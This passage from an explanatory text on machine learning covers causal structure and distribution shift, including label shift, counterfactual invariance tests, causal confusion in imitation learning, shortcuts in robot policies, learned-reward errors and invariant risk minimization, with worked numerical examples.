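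**Selection** can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated variables. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Suppose half the films in each genre are good. Every horror film in the dataset is still good, so a model could learn that horror predicts a high rating. That prediction would be wrong for most of the horror films left out of the dataset.

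**An effect of the label** can also predict the label. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which smoking causes lung cancer, which causes weight loss, so weight loss is a useful sign of cancer. But if doctors screen more people, they will find cancers earlier, and fewer of the patients they diagnose will have lost weight. A model that relies on weight loss would miss many of these early cancers.

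### Causal and anticausal prediction

Causal prediction goes from cause to effect, as in predicting cancer from smoking, while anticausal prediction goes from effect to cause, as in predicting cancer from weight loss. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that anticausal prediction is very common in machine learning. For instance, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of the digit, so a model that reads handwriting predicts a cause from its effect.

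They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. For an input $X$ and a label $Y$, this assumption has different consequences in the two directions:

| | Causal prediction ($X \to Y$) | Anticausal prediction ($Y \to X$) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the population | $P(X)$ | $P(Y)$ |
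| Expected to stay fixed | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ |
| Usually changes as a result | $P(Y)$ | $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ |
| Name of the shift | Covariate shift | Label shift |

A model normally learns $P(Y \mid X)$, so label shift can make it wrong even though the mechanism is the same. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If a share $p$ of a clinic's patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives

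$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}.$$

This risk is 7.5% at a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, and 67% at one where 20% do. A model trained at the first clinic would badly underestimate the risk at the second.

The second clinic can correct the model without diagnosing anyone. If 24% of its patients have the symptom, then $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.24$, so the proportion with the disease, $p$, is 20%. This works only if the symptom's frequency differs between people with and without the disease, and the two clinics' patients differ only in the proportion who are ill.

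Covariate shift should need no such correction, but Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model trained on limited data may fit well only where training inputs were common. They also predict that additional unlabeled inputs should help a model learn anticausal tasks but not causal ones, because $P(X)$ contains information about $P(Y \mid X)$ only in anticausal tasks. Results from three earlier studies supported the prediction.

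Both kinds of shift are idealizations. According to *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018), researchers who assume covariate shift implicitly treat every input as a cause of the label. In the cancer screening example, the new policy changes how often patients with cancer have lost weight, which is neither covariate shift nor label shift.

Even a cause can become a less reliable predictor. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves that $P(Y \mid X)$ can change while every mechanism stays fixed, if an unobserved common cause of $X$ and $Y$ becomes more or less frequent. For example, hazardous jobs may be linked to both smoking and lung cancer. If those jobs become rarer, the cancer rate among smokers will fall, even though smoking is as harmful as before. Butler and colleagues report that, in healthcare, several parts of the distribution usually change at once.

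### A chain of three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues use a chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, in which the model has to predict $Y$ from one of its causes and one of its effects:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $v$, and $N_2$ has variance 1.

$X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise with variance $v$, and $X_2$ by noise with variance 1. As with the noisy core and spurious features in *Freeze then Train*, the best predictor weights each input in inverse proportion to its noise variance:

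$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{1+v}\,X_1 + \frac{v}{1+v}\,X_2.$$

At $v = 1$, both weights are 0.5. At $v = 10$, the weights are 0.09 for the cause and 0.91 for the effect. The best predictor from $X_1$ alone is $\hat{Y} = X_1$, whatever $v$ is.

However, the predictor with the constant weight is less accurate. Its average squared error is $v$, compared with $v/(1+v)$ for the best predictor from both inputs. A predictor that puts weight $b$ on $X_2$ and $1-b$ on $X_1$ has an error of $(1-b)^2 v + b^2$, and the same formula gives its error if $v$ changes after training. The last two rows of the table show the errors when the equation for $X_2$ itself changes.

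| Conditions after training | $X_1$ alone | Both inputs, trained at $v=1$ | Both inputs, trained at $v=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| $v = 10$ | 10.00 | 2.75 | 0.91 |
| $v = 1$, $X_2$ stuck at 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.83 |
| $v = 1$, $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + N_2$ | 1.00 | 3.50 | 7.78 |

When only $v$ changes, the outdated weights are no longer the best, but they still beat $X_1$ alone in both cases. Using $X_2$ becomes harmful when its own equation changes. If $X_2$ were stuck at a very large number instead of 0, the errors in the last two columns would be enormous, while the error of $X_1$ alone would stay at 1. Relying only on the cause therefore reduces accuracy under ordinary conditions but limits the error if the effect stops tracking the label.

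### When is invariance worth its cost?

Arjovsky and colleagues consider all interventions that leave the label's expected value given its causes unchanged. They show that a predictor has the best worst-case performance across these interventions if and only if it uses only the label's direct causes. Such a predictor would be useless for handwritten digits if the intended digit causes the pixels, because no pixel would then be a cause of the label and the predictor would have to ignore the image. A useful digit reader has to assume that people will keep writing digits in roughly the same way.

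Researchers disagree about whether image recognition is anticausal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which one student argues that image recognition is usually causal, because annotators look at the pixels and then choose a label. If annotators everywhere label images the same way, $P(Y \mid X)$ should be stable. The other student replies that some labels have a different origin, such as a biopsy result attached to an X-ray. The answer probably depends on where a dataset's labels come from.

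Requiring $P(Y \mid X)$ to stay fixed can also exclude good evidence. In the two-clinic example, the symptom's relationship to the disease was the same at both clinics, but the chance of disease given the symptom was 7.5% at one and 67% at the other. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) identifies this as a structural difficulty for algorithms that search for invariance in anticausal tasks such as judging a text's sentiment.

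Effects of the label are often worth using if they are stable. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider predicting skin cancer in a new population with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new population, but another may look the same. If it does, a model that uses this second symptom along with the causes is also invariant, and can be more accurate than a model that uses only the causes. A few labelled cases from the new population can help to decide between the two models. For linear regression, the researchers prove that if the models' errors differ by $\Delta$, reliably choosing the better one takes on the order of $1/\Delta$ labelled cases.

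In practice, using only causes as features has often been a poor choice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than those that used only causes, both in the original domain and in new ones. The models that used only causes also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domains.

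*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the non-causal features in these data were stable, while the relationship between several causal features and the label changed. If so, the result is unsurprising and does not contradict the theory. But the objection is little help to someone who has to choose features before seeing the new domain, because in these data, whether a feature was causal was a poor guide to whether it would be stable.

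Sometimes no fixed rule is best in every domain. For example, one annotator may call a sentence offensive and another may not, so $P(Y \mid X)$ differs between them. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove that a model can then do better if it also receives information about the domain, such as the annotator's age.

A model can also adapt by using the parts of the problem that stay the same. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) allows the mechanism that produces the label to change, as long as the average value of one effect of the label stays the same for each combination of label and cause. In the simplest case, the method repeats the second clinic's calculation separately for each value of the cause. If we know how often the symptom occurs in smokers with the disease and in smokers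 without it, we can use its overall frequency among smokers in the new population to calculate how many of them are ill.

### The right test depends on the causal direction

Veitch and colleagues study a narrower kind of invariance, in which a prediction should not change when some irrelevant property $Z$ of the input changes. If $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed had $Z$ been $z$, a predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant when

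$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For example, changing a film's genre should not change the star rating a model predicts from a review. Nobody can observe the review the same person would have written about a different film, so the researchers derived conditions they could test with ordinary data. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of".

| Causal direction | Source of the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$ | An invariant predictor must satisfy |
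|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Common cause or selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Text causes label | Common cause | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Text causes label | Selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The last row also requires that, once $Z$ is known, the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ contain all the useful information about the label.

The unconditional test, $f(X) \perp Z$, requires the predictions to have the same distribution for every value of $Z$. The conditional test, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, requires this only among examples with the same label. If $Z$ is a person's race or sex, these tests are the fairness criteria demographic parity and equalized odds, which usually conflict.

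The wrong test can reject a good model. Suppose a star rating causes the text of a review, and 70% of comedies but only 30% of horror films in the data have high ratings. A model that predicted every rating correctly would fail the unconditional test because it would predict high ratings more often for comedies than for horror films.

The conditional test can also flag a model that ignores the feature being tested. Suppose readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a model predicts their votes from writing quality alone. Suppose also that book reviews get helpful votes more easily than clothing reviews and are usually more positive. A clothing review then has to be better written to be voted helpful, so among the helpful reviews, those of clothing will on average be better written and less positive. Within this group, the model will tend to give less positive reviews higher scores,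 even though it ignores tone.

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the choice of test matters in practice by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty for violating one test or the other. In one experiment, the model predicted the ratings of clothing reviews in which the researchers had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal correlated with the rating. People write reviews to explain their ratings, so the conditional test is the right one here. When the researchers reversed the signal, the model trained with the conditional penalty changed 1.4% of its predictions. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty made the model much less accurate.

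In another anticausal task, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to irrelevant changes than it was with no penalty. The unconditional penalty worked better for predicting helpful votes, where the text causes the label. MultiNLI is anticausal because crowd workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. When MultiNLI examples were grouped by label and negation words, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, while the unconditional penalty did not help.

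*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies the same theory to datasets whose sources differ in how common each label is, which was the problem with the pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from two hospitals. Because disease affects the image, the conditional test applies, and patients with pneumonia should get similar scores at both hospitals. But the scores could also differ because one hospital's patients were more seriously ill, so a failed test would not prove that the model had used the hospital as a shortcut.

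Passing the right test does not guarantee counterfactual invariance either, because the test compares groups rather than individual examples. An invariant predictor may also have to ignore useful evidence. Suppose reviewers write "I couldn't stop laughing" only about comedies they liked. The phrase then indicates a high rating in any collection of reviews. But a reviewer would not have written it if the film had been a drama, so a predictor that is invariant to genre cannot use it.

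## Why can an imitator with more information perform worse?

An effect of the label is a risky cue when the model's own decisions produce it, which is the normal situation for a system that learns to act by imitation. The simplest such method is behavioral cloning, in which a model learns to predict an expert's recorded actions from what the expert observed. If $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the expert's action, training looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule that turns observations into actions) that minimizes

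$$\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,a_t)\,\sim\,\text{expert}}\big[\ell(\pi(o_t),\, a_t)\big].$$

Training a policy to imitate an expert's recorded actions is ERM with actions as labels. But the recordings contain only situations that the expert's actions led to. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine what it sees next. A small mistake can take it into situations the expert never met, where it makes larger mistakes. Deploying the policy therefore causes distribution shift, even if nothing else has changed.

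### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car's camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road, and it drives better despite having less information.

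Suppose the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, and the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 99% accurate on held-out recordings. On the road it never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes. In the notation of interventions,

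$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10,$$

since the driver pays no attention to the light. This failure is called causal confusion: the imitator bases its actions on something correlated with the expert's actions that did not cause them.

To produce this failure deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with and without this information had the same architecture and demonstrations, and both kinds reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. But the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the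 others or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered the validation loss but also lowered the game score.

The same thing had already happened without a planted cue when Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without a record of the car's recent positions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce their figures. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts held-out expert actions, so lower is better.

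| | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision figures have wide margins (± 5.7 with history and ± 2.6 without), but the policy without history did better on all three driving measures. Choosing between the two by validation score would have selected the policy that drove worse.

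### The copycat problem

A history of observations helps an imitator judge how fast things are moving, which a single frame does not show. But it also reveals what the expert has just done, and experts usually keep doing it, so the imitator learns to repeat the last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They give the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, where two consecutive frames are enough to tell whether the car was stopped or moving, and so which pedal the driver was using.

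| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | red | red | red | red | green | green | green | green |
| Expert | brake | brake | brake | brake | go | go | go | go |
| Copycat, tested on the recording | – | brake | brake | brake | brake | go | go | go |
| Copycat, driving | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake |

On the recording, the copycat is wrong only in frame 5, when the light changes, and the expert's next action corrects it. When the copycat drives, nobody corrects it and the car never moves. A longer recording would inflate the test score further, because light changes would be a smaller share of the frames.

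Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated robots. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and imitators with more predictable actions tended to perform worse. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

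In these experiments, policies that saw two frames scored higher on average than policies that saw one in five of the six tasks, though the gain for Hopper was well within the noise. The observations left out velocities, so a second frame supplied motion information that the policy badly needed. Whether history helps therefore depends both on how much the task requires it and on how easily the policy can infer the last action from it.

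### Remedies and what they need

One remedy is to hide the observations that didn't cause the expert's actions, but recordings alone may not be enough to identify them. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable carried about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The irrelevant variable carried 0.027 bits, more than the two true causes (0.013 and 0.019), because the previous state and action almost completely determined all three variables.

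They therefore used experiments. Each of $n$ observed variables either is or is not a cause, which gives $2^n$ possible causal graphs. Instead of training a policy for each, they trained one network that receives a list $G$ of ones and zeros along with the observations, and hid every variable marked zero:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big).$$

Because $G$ is random for each example, the network learns to act on any subset of the variables. The researchers can then find the right subset either by running the policy with different subsets and comparing the rewards, or by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the policy's actions differ most between subsets. They represented the images from Pong with 30 variables, which have about a billion subsets, so they estimated each variable's contribution separately.

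On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs brought performance close to that of policies that were never given the previous action. Expert queries helped on these two tasks but not on the Atari games. The method also needs variables that separate causes from distractions, and both versions did worse when the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together.

In DAgger, an older method, the imitator acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and the imitator trains on those too. The method does not try to identify causes. If the imitator sits at a green light, the expert labels that situation "go", which breaks the correlation between the last action and the next. But the expert has to be available, and for a task like driving, somebody may have to let the imitator get into danger first.

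Wen and colleagues needed only the original recordings, but they had to know in advance that the previous action was the problem. Their policy first compresses the observations into a representation $e_t$. A second network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, and the policy trains to make this hard. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, since the next action is usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, and the policy trains to increase

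$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t,\, a_t),$$

the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the next one is known. This penalizes only information about the past that the next action does not share. The full method also limits how much information $e_t$ can carry. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

| | Walker2D | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 363 | 275 | −38 |
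| Cloning from two frames | 592 | 293 | 820 |
| Causal-graph search, 100 trial runs | 474 | 145 | 714 |
| Removing past-action information | 1,296 | 1,086 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 expert queries | 701 | 978 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 2,170 | 1,120 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 2,428 | 1,780 | 1,336 |

Removing past-action information more than doubled the Walker2D reward, but querying the expert 1,000 times helped much more. The causal-graph search did worse than plain cloning from two frames, probably because it could not separate the variables in these more complex observations. On Hopper, a version that used only the adversary earned more than twice the reward of plain cloning, even though its error in predicting held-out expert actions was more than ten times as high. Wen and colleagues report that the method had not yet significantly improved performance when the observations were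 images.

A different approach is to control how each demonstration begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) start the expert from randomly chosen states and look at the first observation. The method keeps only features that depend on some part of the starting state that also affects the expert's next few actions, and masks the rest. In their CartPole task (balancing a pole on a cart), a colored square showed the previous action. At the start the expert had not yet acted, so the square's color was unrelated to the position of the cart or the pole. The method correctly masked the square, and the policy did nearly as well as when a person had painted over it. On a second task, with a robot arm, a gap remained between the two. The method needs no expert queries or rewards, but someone must be able to set and measure the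 starting state, and it too needs features that separate cleanly.

Human gaze also provides evidence about causes, since people mostly look at what they are using. For *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games, then penalized the imitator when its internal activity was concentrated elsewhere in the image. When the previous action was printed as a number in the corner of the screen, this penalty raised scores by an average of 27% over behavioral cloning and helped in 14 of the games. In Qbert, printing the action cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it only to 5,840. Gaze can indicate that a player ignores the printed number, but not which past moment matters, and the researchers state that their method does not address the copycat problem over time.

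Robotics has largely avoided that problem by leaving history out. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still act on the current observation alone. *BPP* instead uses a vision-language model to pick out a few meaningful past moments for the policy to use. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that more demonstrations make learning from long histories substantially easier, though the number needed depends on the task and the architecture.

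### Robots that ignore the instruction

Recent vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many train on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that recordings within each part of the collection are similar, while the parts differ greatly from one another. The camera angle can therefore indicate which laboratory made a recording, and so which tasks to expect. When the researchers told three models to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a can of Coke, as in a task from a different part of the collection.

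They analyze a collection with two equally large parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each part, task and viewpoint are independent. If $C$ is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within both parts, in bits, the normalized mutual information between task and viewpoint is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

With one task and one viewpoint in each part, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. With four of each, equally common, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I}$ falls to 1/3. This fall overstates the benefit of variety, because the mutual information before normalization is one bit in both cases. You can still tell from the viewpoint which half of the tasks to expect, and $\bar{I}$ falls only because there are more tasks and viewpoints to distinguish. Overlap between the parts reduces the mutual information itself.

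In an experiment with a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a model called $\pi_0$ on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from a second. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. This overlap raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. If the demonstrations are divided evenly among the four combinations of task and viewpoint, the third object halves the mutual information between the two, from 1 bit to 0.5. But adding viewpoints can do harm when the tasks don't share them. In a simulation where each task had its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced success under new combinations to zero.

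A familiar scene can also make the instruction redundant. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instructions from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Success rates fell only from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$. In the one group of tasks where the scene stayed the same and only the goal changed, both models' success rates fell to about 10%.

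When models score well without instructions, the benchmark rarely requires them, but a model might still follow an instruction when it has one. *LangForce* (2026) reports a comparison with the same limitation. A model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. Fang and colleagues therefore also gave the models new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes. On average, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old training task 60.9%. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so lack of skill may explain part of the low success rate, but it does not explain why the robot carried out the old task.

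Their remedy compares the movement $a_{\text{both}}$ that a model proposes from image and instruction with the movement $a_{\text{image}}$ proposed from the image alone, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{image}}), \qquad \omega > 1.$$

This method raised success on the new tasks to 21.7% when used with a separately trained image-only model. The method can only amplify whatever influence the instruction already has.

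A model can also use words in its instructions as shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes cases in which the word "red" triggered a learned downward movement wherever the red object was. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes instructions that trigger a familiar trajectory, which the model then only adjusts using vision. A model can therefore respond to its instructions without connecting them to what the camera shows.

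More demonstrations of the same kind may do little to fix these problems. In *Perturbot* (2026), Liu, Sima and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to put a named object into a named container and tested it on 50 new arrangements. They also tested whether the robot still made the lifting motion after its gripper had closed on nothing. This resembles the copycat problem because lifting had always followed closing in the demonstrations.

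| Training data | Task success | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 42% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 80% |
| Altered and additional kinds of data | 84% | 24% |

The last row combines three changes. Liu and colleagues inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, wrote more detailed instructions, and added pieces of random and failed movements with accurate descriptions. They also tried removing the wrist camera, much like covering the dashboard. The robot was then much less likely to go for a distracting object near its wrist, but task success fell to 26% because it also needed the camera to find the right object.

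Another option is to change the order of training. In *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) first train the part of the model that produces movements, using the position the robot's hand should reach instead of images. They then add vision through a narrow channel that has to predict this position. Across four models, success rates under changed conditions, such as new camera angles and lighting, rose by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points.

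### Rewards learned from preferences

Causal confusion can also affect the goal that a system learns. In preference learning, people compare two examples of behavior and a model learns a reward $r$ that explains their choices. The usual assumption is that they prefer behavior $B$ to behavior $A$ with probability

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

An agent then trains to maximize the learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks with about 52,000 comparisons each. They generated the preferences from a known true reward so they could check the result.

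| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The spoon's position relative to the mouth, $d$, is positive in front of the mouth, so $d$ and the distance $|d|$ shrank together in most of the data. The learned reward favored a lower $d$ instead of a lower $|d|$, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head received a higher reward than feeding the patient.

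Poor training of the agent cannot explain these failures, because the learned reward rated the bad behavior above the good. In the feeding task, the learned reward averaged 277 for the agent trained on it and 124 for the agent trained on the true reward. The error did not show up in the held-out comparisons because they contained little of the kind of behavior the agent later found. As in imitation, the learner's own actions led it to situations where the cue no longer matched the intended feature, and here the agent was also searching for high values of the faulty reward. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied behavior and asking for new preferences as the agent learns. An agent can also learn to pursue a proxy when its training reward is correct, but then the error is in what the agent learned from the reward.

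## Does training across several environments remove shortcuts?

Training across environments is an attempt to find stable predictors without knowing the causal graph. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. A rule that holds equally well in every available environment is more likely to hold in a new one than a rule whose reliability varies.

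Suppose 80% of the cow photographs from one country show green pastures, and 90% of those from another. The strength of the correlation between cows and green varies between the countries, which is a reason to distrust it. Pooling the photographs hides this variation and leaves only a strong correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, point out that researchers often discard such information by shuffling their data. The creators of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike, but this also hid which features of a digit stay the same from writer to writer.

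### Searching for invariant causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a procedure for finding the direct causes of a variable $Y$:

1. Take a subset of the other variables and use it to predict $Y$ in every environment.
2. Reject the subset if the best prediction rule, or the distribution of its errors, differs significantly between environments.
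3. Repeat this for every subset, and keep only the variables that appear in all the subsets that survive.

The full set of direct causes of $Y$ should pass the invariance test, provided that no environment changes how $Y$ arises. Any variable that appears in every subset that passes must then be a direct cause. If the environments hardly differ, even the empty subset passes and the method returns no variables, which is better than a false answer.

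One of their examples compares gene activity in normal cells with gene activity in cells where experimenters had switched off some other gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered cells, so the empty subset failed. Once the researchers accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two groups of cells, so YPL273W is a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

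The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and the variables must be possible causes, which single pixels are not. The test can also be too strict. In the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, it would reject the true cause $X_1$ if the noise in $Y$ differed between environments, because the errors would then differ in size.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for images and other inputs whose causal variables are hidden. A network $\Phi$ turns the input into a representation, and a classifier $w$ turns the representation into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, IRM solves

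$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The first part favors accurate predictions, as ERM does. The second requires that the same classifier on top of the representation be the best one in every environment. For the usual losses, examples with the same representation must then have the same average label in every environment. A representation that includes the green pasture should fail this requirement, because green is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other.

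Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ make the prediction itself and multiplies its output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if all of $\Phi$'s outputs were scaled up slightly. If it is not zero, the model is too confident or not confident enough in that environment, and rescaling its outputs would reduce the loss there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gradient penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary ERM.

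### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a version of MNIST with a planted shortcut. They labeled each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that identified every digit correctly would match the label 75% of the time. They then colored each digit red or green. The color agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

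The penalty's effect is easiest to follow with a square loss, $\tfrac12(\text{prediction} - y)^2$, and with label, digit class and color each written as $+1$ or $-1$. If a feature agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of images, the best prediction from that feature alone is the feature multiplied by $2q - 1$. This multiplier is 0.6 for color in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, while for digit class it is 0.5 in both.

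A model that predicts $c$ times the feature has a gradient of $c^2 - c(2q-1)$. For color, with the compromise value $c = 0.7$, the gradient is $+0.07$ in one environment and $-0.07$ in the other. For the digit, with $c = 0.5$, it is zero in both. But the color rule has a lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.75, and its squared gradients add up to only 0.0098. The digit rule therefore has the lower penalized loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 24.

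| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal color-blind model | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on color. No rule based on digit and color can exceed 85% average accuracy in training, so the network must also have memorized some images. IRMv1's accuracy came fairly close to that of a network trained without color.

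The comparison gave IRMv1 an advantage, however, because its settings were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's were arbitrary, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss. But choosing among the IRMv1 models by their training objective would have picked one with a higher test loss than a model that always predicts zero.

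### How many environments are enough?

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which each feature is the label times some strength, plus normally distributed noise. The strengths of core features are fixed, while those of spurious features vary between environments. They show that if the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only if there are more environments than spurious features.

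Spurious features can otherwise combine into something that looks invariant. Take two spurious features with noise of variance 1:

| Environment | Strength of feature 1 | Strength of feature 2 | Strength of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Training B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The spurious features each vary between A and B, but their sum does not. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and the objective favors using it along with the core features because this lowers the training loss. By itself, the sum predicts the label with 86% accuracy in A and B, but with 14% in the new environment. Each additional environment adds an equation that the combination must satisfy, and when there are more equations than spurious features, there is normally no solution. Photographs probably have far more spurious features than any dataset has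 environments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like ERM on everything else. When there are many spurious features, the predictor uses only core features on nearly all the training data, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. But in an environment that differs even moderately from those in training, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the spurious correlations are strongly reversed in that environment, the predictor is nearly always wrong.

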